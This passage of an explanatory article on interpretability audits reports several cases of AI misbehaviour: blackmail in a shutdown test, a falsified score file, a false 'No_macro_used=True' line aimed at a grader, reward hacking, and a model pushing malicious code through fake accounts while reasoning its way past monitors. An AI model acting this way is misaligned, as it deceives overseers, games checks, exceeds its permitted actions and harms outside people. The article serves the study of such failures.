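In the audit of the planted motive, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues started their verbalizer from the model with the motive, so its weights already contained traces of the invented Oxford paper. Even if an activation contained only a weak sign of odd behaviour, the verbalizer might have filled in the rest from its weights. This is acceptable when auditing what a model has learned, but not when predicting its next action. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports evidence that the descriptions draw on the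 verbalizer's own processing rather than the target's.

A copy can also draw conclusions that the target hasn't drawn. Anthropic's summary of the Activation Oracle research gives the hypothetical example of a model that has noticed several clues about a user without concluding that the user is Irish. An oracle could infer this from the clues itself. Its answer might be true, and the target might be able to reach the same answer if asked, but the answer wouldn't describe the target's current state.

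### Verbalizers that have never seen the secret

The opposite choice is to use a verbalizer that has never encountered the secret, as Karvonen and colleagues did. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied one verbalizer, without further training, to three models with different secret words. All three models read the same text, but the verbalizer gave a different answer for each. The difference must have come from the activations, because neither the text nor the verbalizer's memory can explain it. For these secrets, the experiment answers both of Li and colleagues' objections.

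Karvonen and colleagues also built a version of the shuffled biographies, with 100 people. Their oracles recovered about 14% of the attributes from the open models, compared with about 5% for an untrained verbalizer, and 35% from Claude Haiku 3.5. They point out that the target models' knowledge was fragile, since the models answered more than 80% of open questions correctly but only about 55% of yes-or-no questions about the same facts. The oracles therefore recovered some knowledge that was in neither the text nor their own training, but they missed most of it. These lower recovery rates are probably the better guide to ordinary facts, because facts about 100 people resemble ordinary knowledge more than a single word that governs everything a model says does.

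Bauer and colleagues address the objection about text differently, by comparing an oracle with a model that reads the text. They asked each why a model was about to backtrack in its reasoning. The oracle scored 2.10 out of 5 when given activations from the last 50 tokens, higher than Qwen3-8B with the full text. It scored 1.26 when given only the final activation. However, on a separate set of difficult reasoning tasks, oracles with extra training consistently failed to beat simple linear probes.

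*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes oracles that, after further training, fail to report a concept that is present in the activations. Like a missing SAE feature, a missing report from an oracle is therefore weak evidence that there is no secret.

### Checking descriptions by reconstruction and intervention

Reconstruction tests whether a description reflects the activation or is merely plausible. Given an unrelated description, the reconstructor could do little better than guess the average activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also checked whether the descriptions carried a hidden code between the two models. Paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their points or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, so most of the useful information is in the ordinary meaning of the text.

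A description can score well overall and still contain false claims. One description cited a particular Korean chronicle, but the passage discussed Korean historical records without mentioning that source. On average, deleting true claims hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to show whether a single claim was true. The rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training while the FVE rose. Because the reconstructor is another copy of the same model, it may share the associations that led the verbalizer to the wrong detail.

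Reconstruction is only a partial answer to the objection about text. Some descriptions quote the input, which can help the reconstructor, but they can't quote all of it because they are under 500 tokens long and the passages are longer.

Interventions can test whether the model uses what a description mentions. Claude Opus 4.6 read the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", and the description at the end of the line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers rewrote the description to be about a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and steered the model with the difference between the two reconstructions. About half the time, this changed the rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse" or "house", as intended. But the edited description contained the word "mouse", so the steering might simply have made that word more likely.

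A second edit avoided this problem. The user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt promised a reward for even ones, and the model usually gave an even number. The researchers changed the description to say that even numbers incur a penalty. Steering with the difference produced odd answers more often than steering with a random vector, although the changed words named no number. This suggests that the model used the reward information in the description to choose its answer. However, the original behaviour was sensitive to small changes in the prompt, so this is evidence about one artificial case.

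## Reading features in frontier models

Companies that release large models want to learn things about them that nobody planted, such as whether a model suspects that a test is staged. With no known answer to compare a reading against, researchers have to check it indirectly, by changing the activation or the prompt, or by looking for evidence elsewhere, such as in the training data. Several of the best-documented cases come from Anthropic's audits of its own Claude models, whose activations outsiders can't normally read. Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind, replicated some of Anthropic's J-lens findings on an open model, but that doesn't verify the lens's readings in a particular audit.

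### "Fake" and "fictional" in a blackmail test

In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 works as an email assistant. The emails reveal that a company executive intends to shut the model down and is having an affair. Earlier Claude models sometimes threatened blackmail in this scenario, but Sonnet 4.5 never did. Anthropic applied the J-lens to the prompt, before the model wrote anything. The lens's output included "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt, "leverage" and "blackmail" at the emails about the affair, and "threat" and "survival" at the shutdown notice.

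If the model behaved well partly because it had recognised the test, removing that recognition should make it behave worse. The researchers turned off the J-lens patterns for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario" and ran the test again, and this time the model threatened blackmail in some runs. Its perfect record in the unedited test is therefore a poor predictor of what it would do in a situation it took to be real.

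Anthropic seems right to conclude only that the model may have behaved well partly because it was aware of the test. Removing J-lens vectors can also impair multi-step reasoning, and a model that reasons less well might overlook the objections to blackmail. Removing the vectors for unrelated words that are equally active would help to separate these explanations.

"Fake" also appeared in two other cases. When Claude read search results that contained an attempt to manipulate it, the readings included "injection" and "fake". In a model that researchers had trained to write subtly sabotaged code, the readings at the start of ordinary coding answers included "fake", "secretly", "deliberately" and "fraud", while an unmodified model's readings included no such words. "Fake" referred to a scenario in the earlier case, to search results in the manipulation case, and presumably to the model's own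 code in the sabotage case. The lens gives only the word, so the researcher has to work out from the context what it refers to.

### A falsified score file

Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic asked it to improve a system's performance score. The model edited the score file instead of the system. The J-lens readings included "manipulation" as it typed the false values and "realistic" over the sentence where it decided to make the edit. Anthropic thinks "realistic" probably reflects an intention to make the numbers look plausible.

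Anyone who compared the file with the system could have discovered the falsification without a lens. The lens readings would be more useful for distinguishing deliberate deception from a misunderstanding, but they are weaker evidence here than in the blackmail test because Anthropic describes no experiment that removed the words. "Manipulation" is also an ordinary term for processing data. Researchers could compare these readings with those from a task in which the user openly asks for invented placeholder scores. If "manipulation" and "realistic" appeared there too, they would be weak evidence of intent.

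Anthropic tested one prediction of its general account of the J-space. If a model reasons with representations of things it might say, changing what it would say when asked to reflect should also change what it does when nobody asks. The researchers trained a model only on the answers it would give if interrupted during a task and asked to reflect on its decisions, and not on its behaviour in the tasks. After training, the model behaved dishonestly less often on their evaluations, and words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in the readings.

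The change in behaviour is the better evidence, since training a model to talk about honesty could by itself make "honest" appear in the readings. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a commentary on Anthropic's verbalizers, raises the related concern that rewarding a model for activations that look harmless when decoded would encourage it to satisfy the reader, making the method less useful for audits.

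### From a reading to the training data

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues investigated with their natural language autoencoder, whose verbalizer writes a short description of an activation. In one conversation, the descriptions mentioned Russian before the prompt mentioned vodka, and well before the model switched language. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". Across five conversations, in each of which the model switched to a different language, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned the language the model later used and almost never mentioned other foreign languages.

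This already allowed a forecast of the output, but the researchers also used it to predict what the training data contained. They suspected that it included prompts translated into English and paired with answers in the original language. A model trained on such pairs would learn to look for hints of the user's "real" language. They later found training data that matched this description. Few other audit findings have such good support, because the training data are entirely separate from the activations and the verbalizer.

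In another case, the researchers gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer is 491 and a calculation tool that they had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer in advance and relied on that instead of the tool. The researchers checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each SAE feature contributes to a particular output, and the graph supported it. Features for numbers ending in 91 that were active on the original problem contributed more to the answer than a feature for numbers ending in 92 that was active on the tool's result.

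The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this to mean that the model registered the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive. This interpretation is cautious, and the method often gets details wrong. The researchers trust a claim more if it recurs at several tokens, and true claims about the input text recurred more often than false ones.

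Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, used a macro in a task that prohibited macros and added the line "No_macro_used=True" to its script. The descriptions referred to this line as a way to mislead an unseen grader, although the model wrote nothing about a grader or about misleading one. The descriptions add a possible reason for the false statement, which is visible in the script.

### Measuring unspoken suspicion of a test

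Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. If a model behaves well only in tests, the tests can't predict how it will behave elsewhere. Models sometimes say they suspect a test, but to find unstated suspicions, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from each of Opus 4.6's responses and had the verbalizer describe the activation at each. A grader model then checked the descriptions for signs of evaluation awareness, and one positive description was enough to count the whole response as aware. In a blackmail test where the model's written reasoning expressed no suspicion, one description included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

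Since nobody can observe what the model really believed, the researchers predicted how the measure should change under three conditions.

| What changed | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations instead of real use | More awareness | Above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations; 4% (2 of 50) in a sample of real coding sessions |
| Steering towards or away from awareness | More or less awareness | As predicted on all six evaluations |
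| More realistic prompts | Less awareness | Equal or lower on all eleven evaluations, with several differences within the noise |

The model never mentioned a suspicion in its own text on seven of the ten evaluations with rates above 5%. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* reports a rate of 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark.

The coding sessions are an important control because one wrongly flagged description is enough to flag a whole response. The grader agreed with two researchers on 97% of the descriptions they labeled by hand. If it wrongly flagged 3% of descriptions, and the errors were independent, it would flag 78% of responses with no awareness (1 − 0.97⁵⁰). It flagged only two of the 50 coding sessions (4%), and both were conversations about designing evaluations, so the true false-alarm rate per description must be far lower than 3%. But with so few sessions, the rate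 of flagged responses in real use could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%, so it could be above or below the 5% threshold.

Steering is a weaker check than its consistent results suggest. The researchers added the awareness direction at every layer, including the one the verbalizer reads, so its descriptions may only reflect what they added. Realistic prompts are a better test because they don't require editing the activations. For example, the researchers turned a multiple-choice chemistry question into a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. But the rewritten prompt also looks less like an exam, so a verbalizer that only picked up the prompt's style would mention tests less often too. The researchers told the grader to ignore descriptions that merely mention a task's format, which should reduce this problem.

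The measure also misses cases. On the blackmail evaluation, the model wrote about its suspicion more often than the measure detected it. A sample of 50 random tokens can easily miss a short remark in a long response, but that explains only part of the gap, because descriptions of tokens right next to such remarks didn't mention suspicion either. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use the rates only to compare conditions, not to estimate how often the model believes it is in a test.

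### Do models know when they are reward hacking?

Reward hacking means scoring well on a task without doing what the task was meant to require, for example by finding the answer key. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) studies three open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three benchmarks for AI agents. The share of runs with reward hacking ranged from 50% to 96%. The behaviour included recognising that a task was an evaluation, reasoning about hidden tests, and copying a remembered solution despite instructions to solve the problem independently.

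The researchers found a direction in activation space that accompanies reward hacking. They computed it as a difference between average activations on simple, artificial code examples, much like the direction for correct answers to trivia questions. They then searched internet text for the passages on which the direction was most active. One describes computers built to do well on speed tests without being fast in ordinary use. Another describes a program that turned aerial photographs into maps and hid information in the maps that it would need later.

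Neither passage resembles the code examples, so the direction seems to represent something broader than a coding habit. This is good evidence for a label such as "gaming a measure", but both passages describe cheating by someone or something else. A direction that is active when a model reads about cheating could also be active when it considers a shortcut and rejects it, or when it reviews another program's dishonest code. Evidence that the model recognises its *own* conduct as cheating would require comparisons that keep the topic the same and change only the conduct.

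Goodfire reports that probes based on this kind of signal catch cases that language models miss when they read the written reasoning, and that the probes generalise well beyond their training data. Both findings support using the probes in practice. Any accuracy score still needs to be compared with the rate of hacking, because on a benchmark where 96% of runs involve hacking, predicting hacking every time would be right 96% of the time.

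Serious incidents, by contrast, are very rare. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an initial filter flagged, and the researchers found four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. A probe that wrongly flagged one transcript in a thousand would have produced about 481,000 false alarms. Activation probes need much less computation than having a language model read everything, so they are attractive as an initial filter, but people would still need another method to examine the transcripts they flag.

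The evidence supports the word "decodable" better than "know", which Goodfire puts in quotation marks in the text but not in the title. To show that models use the signal, researchers could remove the direction during a task and see whether the hacking changes in a predictable way. For example, the model might stop hiding what it does. Even then, knowledge would require more, such as the model applying the same judgement when someone asks if its solution is legitimate. An incident in July 2026 showed how far a model's answer to such a question can differ from its actions.

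### Stated judgement and action in the Mythos 5 incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise that involved retrieving protected data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off. It submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted. The model had referred to the people it targeted as "personas". Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that, as of August, the institute did not yet know how far the model had believed it was in a fictional scenario.

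*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this by recreating the moment just before the model submitted the code. In long tasks, a model periodically works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers added up to 16 pieces of information to that summary, indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise and that the internet was real. They then either let the model continue in a simulation or asked it directly about the maintainer and the scope of the exercise.

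With about four additions, the model said more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16, it still attacked in every run. The added facts should have led the model not to attack. They changed what it said, but the researchers saw no sign that it used them in deciding whether to attack. An explicit prohibition had a large effect: when the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model attacked in only 3 of 25 runs.

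A follow-up question may prompt a judgement that the model hadn't already made, because it lets the model put together clues that it hadn't combined before. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give this as a reason to prefer activation readings to follow-up questions. The wording of the question also affects the results. Five other models also often attacked in situations where they said an attack would cause real harm. But when the question was only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch between answers and actions was clear in just three models, including Mythos 5.

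The written reasoning doesn't settle what Mythos 5 believed either. The model often inferred that the maintainer was simulated because there was a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which a human programmer could just as well have written. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, and every one they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They call this "motivated reasoning" and warn that it could make an attack look acceptable to anyone monitoring the model's reasoning.

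It could also mislead someone reading activations. Suppose a lens had shown "fake" just before the attack. The model might have mistaken the maintainer for part of the exercise, or it might have convinced itself of this because the belief allowed it to continue the task. The lens would show the same word in either case. Taking readings earlier in the task would help distinguish the two, because a sincere mistake should appear before the model needs a justification for continuing.

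Järviniemi and colleagues worked from behaviour and written reasoning, and they acknowledge that evidence from the model is hard to verify. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), a separate investigation, reports unsanctioned actions in nine of the institute's 43 runs. Anthropic's interpretability team has put considerable effort into such investigations, which often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

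In a larger experiment, Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models from Anthropic and OpenAI through 100 simulated exercises. They recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and, when it didn't, the main reason in its written reasoning.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
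| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 behaved equally well by this measure, but their stated reasons suggest that GPT-5.5 would be more likely to attack if someone removed the practical barriers. Information about a model's internal state would be most valuable for forecasts like this, provided it was more trustworthy than the model's stated reasons.

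The improvement in Anthropic's newer models is also ambiguous. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that its alignment was being tested in only 2% of runs, and later Anthropic models did so much more often in their reasoning. The later models may have become better behaved or better at recognising tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about which explanation is right. One way to investigate would be to suppress the newer models' awareness of being tested, as in the blackmail test.

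### Two laboratories change course

The two best-known interpretability teams have moved towards practical problems of this sort. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to "pragmatic interpretability", which means working directly on problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measuring progress by experiment. The team recommends testing ideas on proxy tasks, which are measurable stand-ins for the real goal. It also recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting, probing or reading a model's written reasoning, and designing something more complicated only if those fail. It welcomes exploration out of curiosity within a time limit, as long as researchers then check their findings on a proxy task.

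Anthropic made a similar change a year later. Its interpretability team had mainly aimed to fully understand models' mechanisms by breaking them into components and working out how these interact. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a shift to research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with basic research on how models think and generalise. One reason is the need to investigate incidents, and another is that models' written reasoning may be getting less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

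This complicates DeepMind's advice to start with simple methods. Reading a model's written reasoning is one of the baselines that an interpretability method has to beat. If that baseline gets worse, a method that adds nothing today may become useful. But activation readings may also become less informative as models change, since nobody has shown that they won't.

*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, an essay critical of DeepMind's approach, objects to judging interpretability this way. It argues that interpretability has burdens that methods without access to a model's internals avoid, so a direct comparison favours work that passes the test over work that produces understanding. It also argues that natural language autoencoders fail by both standards, because nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a description and the verbalizer may have made the description up. Despite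 these weaknesses, the descriptions were useful in the language-switching case, because they led to a specific claim about the training data that the researchers could check without knowing how the verbalizer had produced the descriptions.

In the October 2026 dispute over Goodfire's neuron descriptions, testingthewaters wanted to judge interpretability by whether it predicts behaviour in unfamiliar situations better than reading the prompt does. The readings from the falsified score file achieve very little by that standard, since they accompany an action that was already visible. The blackmail experiment does better because it revealed behaviour that the unedited test never produced.

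Someone investigating an incident usually starts with a single transcript of something that has already happened, which makes advance prediction a demanding standard. They can still make predictions about unexamined evidence, such as a batch of training data or the outcome of a rerun with one fact changed. Writing these predictions down before looking would make it harder to fit an explanation to a suggestive list of words afterwards.
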